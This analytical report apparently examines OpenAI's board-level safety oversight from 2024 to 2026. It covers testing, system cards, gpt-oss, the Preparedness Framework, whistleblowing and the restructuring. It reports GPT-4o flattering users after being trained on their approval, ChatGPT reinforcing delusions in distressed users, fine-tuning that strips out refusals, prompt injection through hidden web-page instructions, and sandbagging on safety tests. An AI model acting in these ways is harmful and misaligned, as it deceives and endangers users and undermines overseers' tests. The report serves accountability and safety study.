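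A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model that the company develops further before release. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It credited automation with making tests faster, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation probably explains part of the change, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automated tests find only the kinds of problem that people design them to find, and two weeks later OpenAI released an update with a fault that none of its tests covered.

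Heidecke is a manager, and nothing public shows a director asking for more time to test o3. This case is an absent change.

### Launches without a safety report

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI gave its highest-paying ChatGPT subscribers deep research, a tool that browses the web for several minutes and then writes a report. It published the system card, which contains the safety results, more than three weeks later, on 25 February, when it opened the tool to more customers. OpenAI had published GPT-4o's system card almost three months after launch, but o1-preview's on launch day.

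In mid-April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had omitted the card because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of AI capability. A spokesperson later referred CyberScoop to the newly rewritten Preparedness Framework, which focuses on launches with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 post in which the company said it would prioritize safety testing for models more powerful than the industry's current best.

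OpenAI was following its own rules, and it had built GPT-4.1 mainly for software developers. But GPT-4o had a full system card, and GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher on a benchmark of software tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, making it available to ordinary consumers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, criticised the framework's focus on frontier models. Goldman and Kahn noted that OpenAI and its competitors had used technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing safety evaluations of powerful new models.

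The definition may also affect which releases the directors hear about. Management briefs the SSC on "major" releases. If a model considered too minor to need a system card is also considered too minor for a briefing, the committee could learn of it from the news, as the prior board learned of ChatGPT.

OpenAI had cited its system cards as a long-standing practice when it published the committee's recommendations on transparency. There is no public sign that a director objected when the company released GPT-4.1 without a system card or published the one for deep research late. Both launches count as cases where oversight led to no visible change.

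### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI regularly retrains the model behind ChatGPT and made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. For the April 2025 update, engineers prepared many versions and tried the most promising on a small share of users. Four employees told The New York Times that these users preferred a version staff called HH and were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day when using it (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

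The flattery came from the way OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, for example for accuracy and safety. This time it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to agree. OpenAI said in its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that its changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

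Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks, tries the model on some users, and asks experienced staff to talk to it. HH did well on the automated tests, but none of them measured this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

After talking to HH, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the model "felt off". It was too eager to prolong a conversation and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI described milder concerns, saying that its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style.

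Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but left the word out of its formal test results. The difference still matters, because a vague feeling that a model is slightly off is weak grounds for cancelling a launch, and staff who had recognised a known danger would have had a much stronger case.

OpenAI launched HH anyway, starting the rollout on 24 April and finishing it the next day, when Altman announced on X that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

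By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which removed much of the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. The switch took about 24 hours, but the restored version, from late March, had a milder form of the same fault. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had been "too sycophant-y". OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

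### Who decided

OpenAI was unusually frank about its mistake, but it did not name anyone responsible. It wrote that "we" weighed the testers' doubts against the good test results and launched the model because users liked it, and that this "was the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but they do not report who made the final decision to release or withdraw it.

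The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is shorter and no more specific. Neither account mentions the board or the SSC.

In the fuller account, OpenAI also said it would formally treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch. It promised to do so even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user statistics looked good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts might have stopped HH. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

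In September 2024, OpenAI promised that the SSC would approve its launch criteria. Eight months later, the company changed what could block a launch and did not say whether the committee had seen or approved the new rules.

The SSC did not stop the launch. It had authority over launches and monitoring, but OpenAI credited the withdrawal and the new rules only to "we", so the committee's part in them is unclear. Four part-time directors could not reasonably be expected to run an emergency withdrawal over a weekend. They could have had more influence before the launch if somebody had told them that experienced testers disliked the model. That may well not have happened, because OpenAI checked for catastrophic risks only in potential frontier models and expected this update to be fairly subtle.

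A chatbot's personality would have fallen within the committee's remit. In an Associated Press interview that Fortune published in November 2025, Kolter said the SSC dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" in widely used AI systems, though he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release.

### The users in distress

HH was available for only a few days, but the wider problem lasted for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Their reporting cannot establish how many would have fallen ill anyway, but it does show that the problem was serious enough for a safety committee to ask about.

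In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. Altman forwarded them to a few lieutenants. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, said the emails first brought the new behaviour to the company's attention.

OpenAI had promised the SSC regular reports on how it monitored models after release. But in early 2025 the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Even a director who read every monitoring report could therefore have missed such cases.

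The improvements came later, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to management and staff. Heidecke presented his team's plans for protecting vulnerable users in June. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August as its new default model, flattered people less and challenged delusional ideas more often. A team from Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. After the launch, Heidecke's team estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 of the 800 million people using it weekly, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

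In October Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. One goal in an accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and would relax some restrictions, then later allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being. It could also have asked the SSC, but there is no public sign that it did. Nobody has publicly credited the directors with the safeguards, and no public evidence shows that they influenced the later relaxation.

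### A model that OpenAI could not take back

Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing its first open-weight language model in years. In June 2025 Altman postponed it until later in the summer, saying researchers had achieved something unexpected that needed more time. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again without setting a new date. He said OpenAI needed "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. The company released the model on 5 August in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

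When OpenAI keeps a model's weights on its own computers, it can add a filter, ban a customer or restore an older version, as it did with GPT-4o in about a day. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them privately. The larger gpt-oss model takes up about 61 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. If OpenAI discovered a dangerous flaw, deleting its own copy would not stop the downloaded copies from working.

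Users can also change the weights. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a criminal could train gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, and that the company would have no way to add new safeguards or revoke access. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, giving the same reason for the delay: "This one can't be deprecated", meaning retired from use.

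Waiting had a commercial cost. Phillips wrote in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* that the delay showed OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese companies in open models. OpenAI therefore had good reason to hurry, which makes its safety explanation more believable. A delay can also hide ordinary technical trouble, but OpenAI published enough about its tests to show that it did a good deal of safety work.

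### Attacking gpt-oss before release

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They imagined a technically skilled attacker with good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

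They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, while its scores on general tests could stay about the same. The safety training in gpt-oss would therefore not stop a capable attacker, so OpenAI had to base its release decision on what the model could do once it stopped refusing.

Next they trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another at hacking. OpenAI compared the results with those of human experts and of its own o3:

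| Test | Compared with | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Median expert score of 42% | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% | Below |
| Practical know-how across the stages of creating a biological threat | 80th-percentile expert score of 63% | Above |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | o3's score | 3 percentage points lower |
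| Attacks on a simulated computer network | Completing an attack | None completed, even with hints |

The retrained model knew a lot of biology but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. It did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss fell below the threshold too.

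The researchers also asked whether the release would give attackers anything new. They found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models already available to download. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the retrained version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a model from DeepSeek. The real difference was probably smaller, because the researchers did not give the competing models the same dangerous training. They added two other Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out in July while the work was under way, so at least some of the testing took place during the delay.

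OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11. For example, it added training data on laboratory errors and wrote a new test with questions not available online.

METR (2025), which made 17 of the recommendations, published its own account of the review. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR judged that the company had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations. The sixth was to set clear criteria for calling a model high-risk. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them.

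Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss did worse than experts on some tests, but not how close it came to OpenAI's limit. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI, which made METR remove a reference to a confidential draft. METR said its conclusions had not changed.

No one was credited with the postponement. Altman announced it, saying "we" needed it, and Clark spoke for the research team. METR's recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and the SAG. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the test results "contributed to our decision to release the model" but did not say who made the decision.

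The SSC may have asked for the delay. Kolter had researched how to defeat safeguards, so he was an obvious person to worry about a release that let attackers remove them, and this may be one of the delays he testified the committee had requested. It is just as possible that Clark's team asked Altman for more time and the directors heard about it afterwards.

Confidentiality does not fully explain why OpenAI said nothing about the directors. In the gpt-oss model card, the company summarised the changes it had made in response to outside reviewers and explained why it had rejected three of their most urgent suggestions. It could have described any request from the SSC in similar terms, for instance that the committee had asked for another biology test, without helping an attacker.

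### The first launches treated as high biological risk

The committee's clearest appearance in 2025 came in June, before any of these summer launches. In a post about preparing for future models' biological abilities, OpenAI wrote that the SSC "has reviewed our approach". That approach included hiring biologists to work with experts in defeating safeguards, and protecting model weights with several layers of security.

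This is better evidence of oversight than the committee's review of o1, which OpenAI disclosed only after the launch. In June the directors were looking at safeguards for unreleased models, when they could still change those safeguards. But OpenAI also said that it was already using early versions of the plan, and it did not mention any changes the committee had requested.

On 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run computer programs and use a customer's files to complete a task. It was the first launch OpenAI treated as high-risk in biology, a category for models that could give a beginner meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but chose to be cautious. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability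 to aid*, noted that the launch came amid growing competition to build AI agents. In August, OpenAI applied the same precaution to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5.

In the system cards, OpenAI announces the high rating with the words "we have decided", without naming the person or body that decided. It can still launch a model with that rating, but must add safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently. Under the Preparedness Framework, management was responsible for judging whether the safeguards for both launches were sufficient, with oversight from the SSC. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an outside analysis, points out that the rules let the chief executive override any safety recommendation.

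ChatGPT agent also created risks unrelated to biology. A criminal could hide instructions on a web page to trick the model into sending out a customer's private data. In one set of tests, it resisted such attacks 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI agent based on o3. These figures cover the model alone, without the filters and monitors around it. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch and restricted its command-line access to the internet. Nothing in OpenAI's description of these limits indicates that a director asked for them.

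OpenAI was more cautious with ChatGPT agent than with gpt-oss. It treated the agent as high-risk without firm evidence, even though it could withdraw the agent at any time. Less than three weeks later, it released the weights of gpt-oss, which it could not withdraw, because the tests had not shown a high risk. This is defensible, since gpt-oss was the weaker model and people could already download others of similar ability. But treating gpt-oss as high-risk on the same precautionary grounds would have made it very hard to release, because attackers could have removed any safeguards OpenAI had. The views of four outside directors on whether to take that risk would be useful, but the public has only the views of the staff.

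OpenAI says the SSC reviewed its approach to biology, but it does not say the committee changed the safeguards or the date of either high-risk launch.

Outsiders also had trouble checking the safeguards OpenAI did promise. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of the system card, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it claimed to have the security controls that its framework requires for high-risk models. It added that the requirements were too vague for anyone outside the company to disprove such a claim. The plan that the SSC reviewed in June included measures against the theft of model weights. Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, was well qualified to assess them, but OpenAI did not publish the committee's assessment.

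## Exit agreements, whistleblowing and the Preparedness Framework

Outsiders can track written policies more easily than launches because they can compare old and new texts, but they need other evidence to learn who wanted a change. The first policy to come under public scrutiny after the new directors took office was one OpenAI had kept secret.

### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value that vests, or becomes theirs, over time. Employees normally regard vested equity as money they have already earned. On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to choose between keeping their vested equity and being free to criticise the company. The exit agreement banned them from criticising OpenAI for life and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to a Vox passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents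 Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

According to a second Vox article, reposted by North County Cruisers, departing employees lost their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days, under the documents of the holding company that handled staff equity. The release OpenAI sent them came with the ban on criticism. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review it, a representative repeated the deadline.

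Another former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI stopped warning him that it could cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be unable to sell it. The company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so staff can sell them only in occasional tender offers, when investors buy shares from them. Someone excluded from every tender offer might own equity worth millions of dollars on paper but have no way to turn it into cash. OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

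The holding company's documents also let OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", cut to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and choose who took part in a tender offer.

### Who had signed the documents

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed and that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

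The documents Vox obtained make it harder to believe that the company's leaders were unaware of the terms. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed a termination letter that told departing employees in plain language to sign the release if they wanted to keep their equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisclosure agreement. The holding company's documents, dated 10 April 2023, had three signatures, all Altman's. These documents were probably the Aestas agreement, which contained the warning about profits. A source close to the company complained to Vox that documents meant to put the mission first had instead created several ways to retaliate against critics.

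Altman's signature proves that he approved the agreement, but he may not have read every clause, as chief executives sign many long contracts drafted by their lawyers. However, in a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, but had much of his savings in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. That makes him a more credible witness than most of Altman's critics, but the passages Goldman quotes don't explain how he knew what Altman knew. OpenAI did not respond directly to the accusation.

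### The withdrawal

OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit paperwork and released most former staff from it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company made an exception where it had also promised not to criticise the employee.

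In June OpenAI told staff that current and former employees could now take part equally in its tender offers. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier offers had penalised people who joined competitors. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement to Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, though both could be true if the penalty limited how much they could sell.

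The nonprofit board had authority over all of this and a good reason to care, because former staff who cannot criticise a company in public cannot warn its directors that way either. But Altman and Kwon made the apologies, and OpenAI used "we" when describing the repairs. Although Altman was a director again by then, he apologised for how he had run the company and did not mention the board.

The directors may have pressed for the change in private. Kwon's team noticed the provision in about April, soon after the board announced its new governance measures, and a director's question could have prompted someone to look. Press coverage is a likelier cause of the withdrawal, since the provision had lasted about five years and OpenAI withdrew it within a week of Vox's first article. The reform counts as an uncredited change.

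### Complaints to the regulator and questions from Congress

In a letter of 1 July 2024, representatives of anonymous whistleblowers asked the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to act against OpenAI. The whistleblowers had already filed a formal complaint, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The SEC prohibits companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations to it.

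Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, quoted the whistleblowers' four main allegations in a letter to Altman:

- The bans on criticism made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements themselves broke the law.
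- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

If the allegations were correct, cancelling the threat to equity solved only part of the problem, because employees might still have believed they needed OpenAI's permission to contact the SEC. The company responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to report to any government agency, and that it had updated its documents. Warren and Trahan asked which document prevailed if the employee handbook contradicted an employee's signed agreement. The answer mattered because a right in the handbook would offer little protection to an employee who had signed it away.

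Three sets of legislators wrote to Altman that summer. In a letter that Senator Schatz's office (2024) published in July, five senators asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would stop using tender offers to penalise critics and who its whistleblowing channels reported to. They pointed out that OpenAI already required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers. Kwon replied on 31 July that the company would not enforce bans on criticism except in specific cases, NDTV reported.

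The next day Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked OpenAI for the revised agreements and the number of employees who had sought to disclose information to federal authorities. His staff had spoken to OpenAI twice in July to request records. A spokesperson for the senator said OpenAI had not yet provided them (Press Herald, 2024).

Warren and Trahan asked the questions closest to the directors' own work: how many reports the anonymous hotline had received, how many had gone to the board, and what investigations the board's audit committee had conducted into Altman's conflicts of interest. OpenAI's (2026) public page about its whistleblowing policy gives neither number.

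### Where a complaint goes

In the published version of its Raising Concerns Policy, dated October, OpenAI (2024) promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if the concern turns out to be mistaken. It also states that staff may report to the SEC and other government agencies. They can complain internally to a manager, human resources or the legal team, or anonymously through a hotline called the Integrity Line.

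How the company handles a complaint depends on its type. Suppose an employee discovers that a colleague has falsified the safety tests of Heron, the invented model. The company must investigate this as alleged misconduct, and it takes certain categories of misconduct directly to the board's Audit Committee. Suppose instead that the tests are genuine but the employee thinks a week was too short for them. The policy treats disagreements about "research and product roadmap or launches" as concerns about business decisions and refers them to the teams responsible for the subject. The people who planned the launch could therefore receive the employee's objection to it.

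Most of the staff complaints about GPT-4o's rushed testing would have belonged in the second group, unless someone could show that the company had broken its own rules. OpenAI did not list the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) among the places staff could take a concern. Safety staff may have reached the committee anyway through the regular meetings OpenAI had promised, but an engineer on another team had no obvious way to do so.

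The later page also says who reads reports to the hotline, which OpenAI's original announcement did not. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reported violations, and "certain issues" may go to the Audit Committee. Company staff therefore decide much of what the directors see. This is normal in a large business, but the prior board had complained that it could not rely on what management told it.

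In January 2026 OpenAI revised its Raising Concerns Policy and added a separate category for AI safety concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy of any frontier AI company. AIWI is an outside group that campaigns for AI companies to publish these policies, and it had sent OpenAI's leaders a detailed assessment of the 2024 version. It therefore has a better documented claim to have influenced the policy than any director does. The board can take credit for the hotline, but no one has been credited with the October 2024 policy.

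### What changed in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI replaced its main safety policy on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report on shorter testing. The new version defined severe harm more precisely, specifying thousands of victims where the 2023 version had "many".

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Graded risk category | Tracked Category |
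| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Graded risk category | Research Category |
| Cyberattacks | Graded risk category | Tracked Category |
| Model autonomy | Graded risk category | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to research |
| Persuasion | Graded risk category | Outside the framework |
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical |
| Condition for release | Medium or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a High model |
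| Condition for further development | High or lower after safeguards | Safeguards during development for a Critical model |

OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A risk is net new if people could not have caused the same harm with the tools of about 2021. Capabilities that do not meet these criteria but still concern the company can become Research Categories, which staff study without setting a threshold that would block a release. One example is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use.

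In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. For self-improvement, High is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical includes a sustained period of AI research at five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI had not yet worked out adequate safeguards for Critical models, and promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

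The company said it dropped "low" and "medium" because it had not used those grades in running its preparedness work. That is largely true of releases, since a medium rating never blocked one. But the grades gave outsiders an early warning. When o1-preview's weapons rating rose from low to medium, readers could see that the assessed risk was increasing months before any model reached High.

### The case for the new version and the case against

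OpenAI had a strong technical argument for changing how it judged safeguards. Its 2023 method, which repeated the same tests after safeguards were added, gave good scores to a model that refused dangerous questions, even if a patient attacker could talk it out of refusing. The company has since called this method flawed and replaced it with a Safeguards Report, in which staff set out each way the harm could happen, the evidence that a safeguard would prevent it and the risk that remains. They must consider both a model that causes harm on its own initiative and a criminal who uses one to cause harm.

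The new version also lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. They can report suspected breaches of the framework under the whistleblowing policy, and an engineer worried about Heron could use the summary to support a complaint.

The release rule now depends more on judgment. The earlier standard, "medium or lower", was crude, but outsiders could tell whether OpenAI had met it. The new requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk has no numerical threshold, and the company's examples of suitable safeguards are only illustrations. OpenAI asks the Safety Advisory Group to make its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI also shifted from safety drills to continuous testing, and relied more on automated evaluations so that it could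 release models more often. Deeper expert tests are optional for many models.

The removal of persuasion attracted the most attention. Goldman and Kahn reported it under a headline about mass manipulation and disinformation. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. It argued that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

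This argument has some merit, since a persuasive chatbot does not kill thousands of people the way an engineered virus might. But persuasion was the category behind the internal dispute over GPT-4o's rating. From April 2025, a persuasion score could no longer hold back a model. Ten days after that change, the company finished rolling out the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

### When a rival is less careful

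The most contentious addition allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a kind of risk if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

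The argument in favour is that safeguards achieve little once the same dangerous capability is available elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that helps make a biological weapon, a strict filter on ChatGPT will barely slow a terrorist but will inconvenience legitimate scientists. A company that commits to rules its competitors ignore may also lose customers to the least careful of them.

This lets the least careful company set the standard. If a rival released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still have better ones. Each reckless release also makes the condition about overall risk easier to meet, because the next model adds less to the existing danger. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. The duty to announce any adjustment should help, since critics could object, but the announcement can come too late to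 prevent a launch.

The clause is also in tension with another part of the framework. OpenAI measures a model's biological capability against the tools available in 2021, so that a new model does not look harmless just because it adds little to the previous year's AI. But when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are adequate, it considers the risk that other companies' models have already created. Those companies' releases can therefore reduce the safeguards OpenAI requires for a model, even though they cannot lower its capability rating.

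A company would want directors with no stake in the launch to be involved in a decision to relax safety rules because of a competitor. The framework does not require the SSC's consent to such a decision.

### Who approved the new text

OpenAI has not named the people who approved the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, though the framework leaves later updates to management. In its announcement, the company thanked internal teams, outside researchers and industry peers, but no directors.

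OpenAI had promised in September 2024 that the SSC would approve an integrated framework with launch criteria. The Preparedness Framework was the obvious place for those criteria, but there is no public record that the committee approved it. If the promised framework was a separate document, OpenAI adopted new release thresholds while that document had still not appeared.

The SSC may have read and approved the rewritten text in private, and companies don't normally list every board approval in a blog post. But OpenAI had made a public commitment about this approval, and one sentence in the post would have shown that it kept that commitment. The rewriting is an uncredited change, but a dated minute of the SSC's approval could move it to the credited group.

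### After the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework for catastrophes, and the death of one user falls far below its definition of severe harm. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had become their son's confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also blamed the hurried safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he had used.

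OpenAI acknowledged the same day that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it announced that parents would soon be able to link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. It also planned to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which it considered better at following safety rules. In mid-September Altman said the company was building a system to estimate users' ages and would give people the under-18 version when in doubt. The parental controls launched at the end of that month.

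The speed of the first announcements suggests the lawsuit influenced their timing, but it was not the only cause, since Heidecke had presented his team's plans in June. OpenAI said it was taking advice from physicians and a new council of experts on well-being, and that it remained responsible for its own choices. It did not credit the board or the SSC in these announcements.

The protections are therefore another change not credited to the committee. They fell within its remit as Kolter later described it, and the directors could have asked about teenagers at any time after the strange emails reached Altman in March. Evidence that they asked before August would be the best sign yet that the committee had influenced an ordinary product, but it would also raise the question of why parents had to wait until September for the controls.

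## The restructuring and the attorneys general

OpenAI could not restructure without a decision by its nonprofit board, so the directors' role is easier to see in the restructuring than in any launch or policy. In little more than four months, they proposed giving up the charity's control of the business, rejected Elon Musk's offer for the charity, and then decided that the charity would keep control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining the plans and obtained written commitments about the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) before the restructuring closed in October 2025.

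### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that its board was considering a new structure. The business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and the PBC would "run and control" OpenAI's operations. The charity would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers and would hire its own staff to pursue projects in fields such as health care, education and science.

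Under this plan the charity would have become a rich foundation with no more say over OpenAI's models than any other minority shareholder. Its directors would not have had the power to dismiss the chief executive, which the prior board used in 2023. OpenAI did not mention the SSC in the announcement or explain who would oversee launches.

OpenAI argued that it needed to restructure to raise money. It said that investors wanted to back it but, given the sums involved, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its lawyers later wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California, that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the structure. The money OpenAI did raise came on condition that it change the structure soon. The directors therefore had a real funding problem, but investors could have received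 ordinary shares without the charity giving up control.

As The News International pointed out, a PBC's duty to balance its purpose against profit does not guarantee that the purpose comes first. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" and asked how voting rights would be divided, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a well-funded charity would leave the PBC too free to become a "normal company". Meta, a competitor, also urged California to block the conversion.

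The plan would also have weakened oversight by the attorneys general, who supervise charities but not public benefit corporations. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), only the new company's shareholders could have taken action if it had ignored its mission.

### Musk's offer

In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets. Altman dismissed the offer within days, and the directors unanimously rejected it on 14 February. Taylor said OpenAI was "not for sale", and the board's lawyer, Andrew Nussbaum, said the directors' only fiduciary duty was to the mission (Ghaffary and Metz 2025, *OpenAI is not for sale*).

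The directors had good reasons to refuse. Musk owned a rival AI company and was suing OpenAI. His lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI halted its conversion, which suggests he cared at least as much about stopping the restructuring as about buying the charity. Taylor testified in 2026 that an attempt by for-profit investors to acquire the charity "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). But Altman had already refused the offer, so the vote did not test whether the directors would overrule him.

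The bid also made the December plan more expensive. Press reports in January had put the charity's proposed stake at about $30 billion, less than a third of what Musk was offering. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told Ghaffary and Metz that the board was entitled to refuse the bid but could not "ignore the ramifications" for the value of the charity's assets. A larger stake for the charity would leave less for investors.

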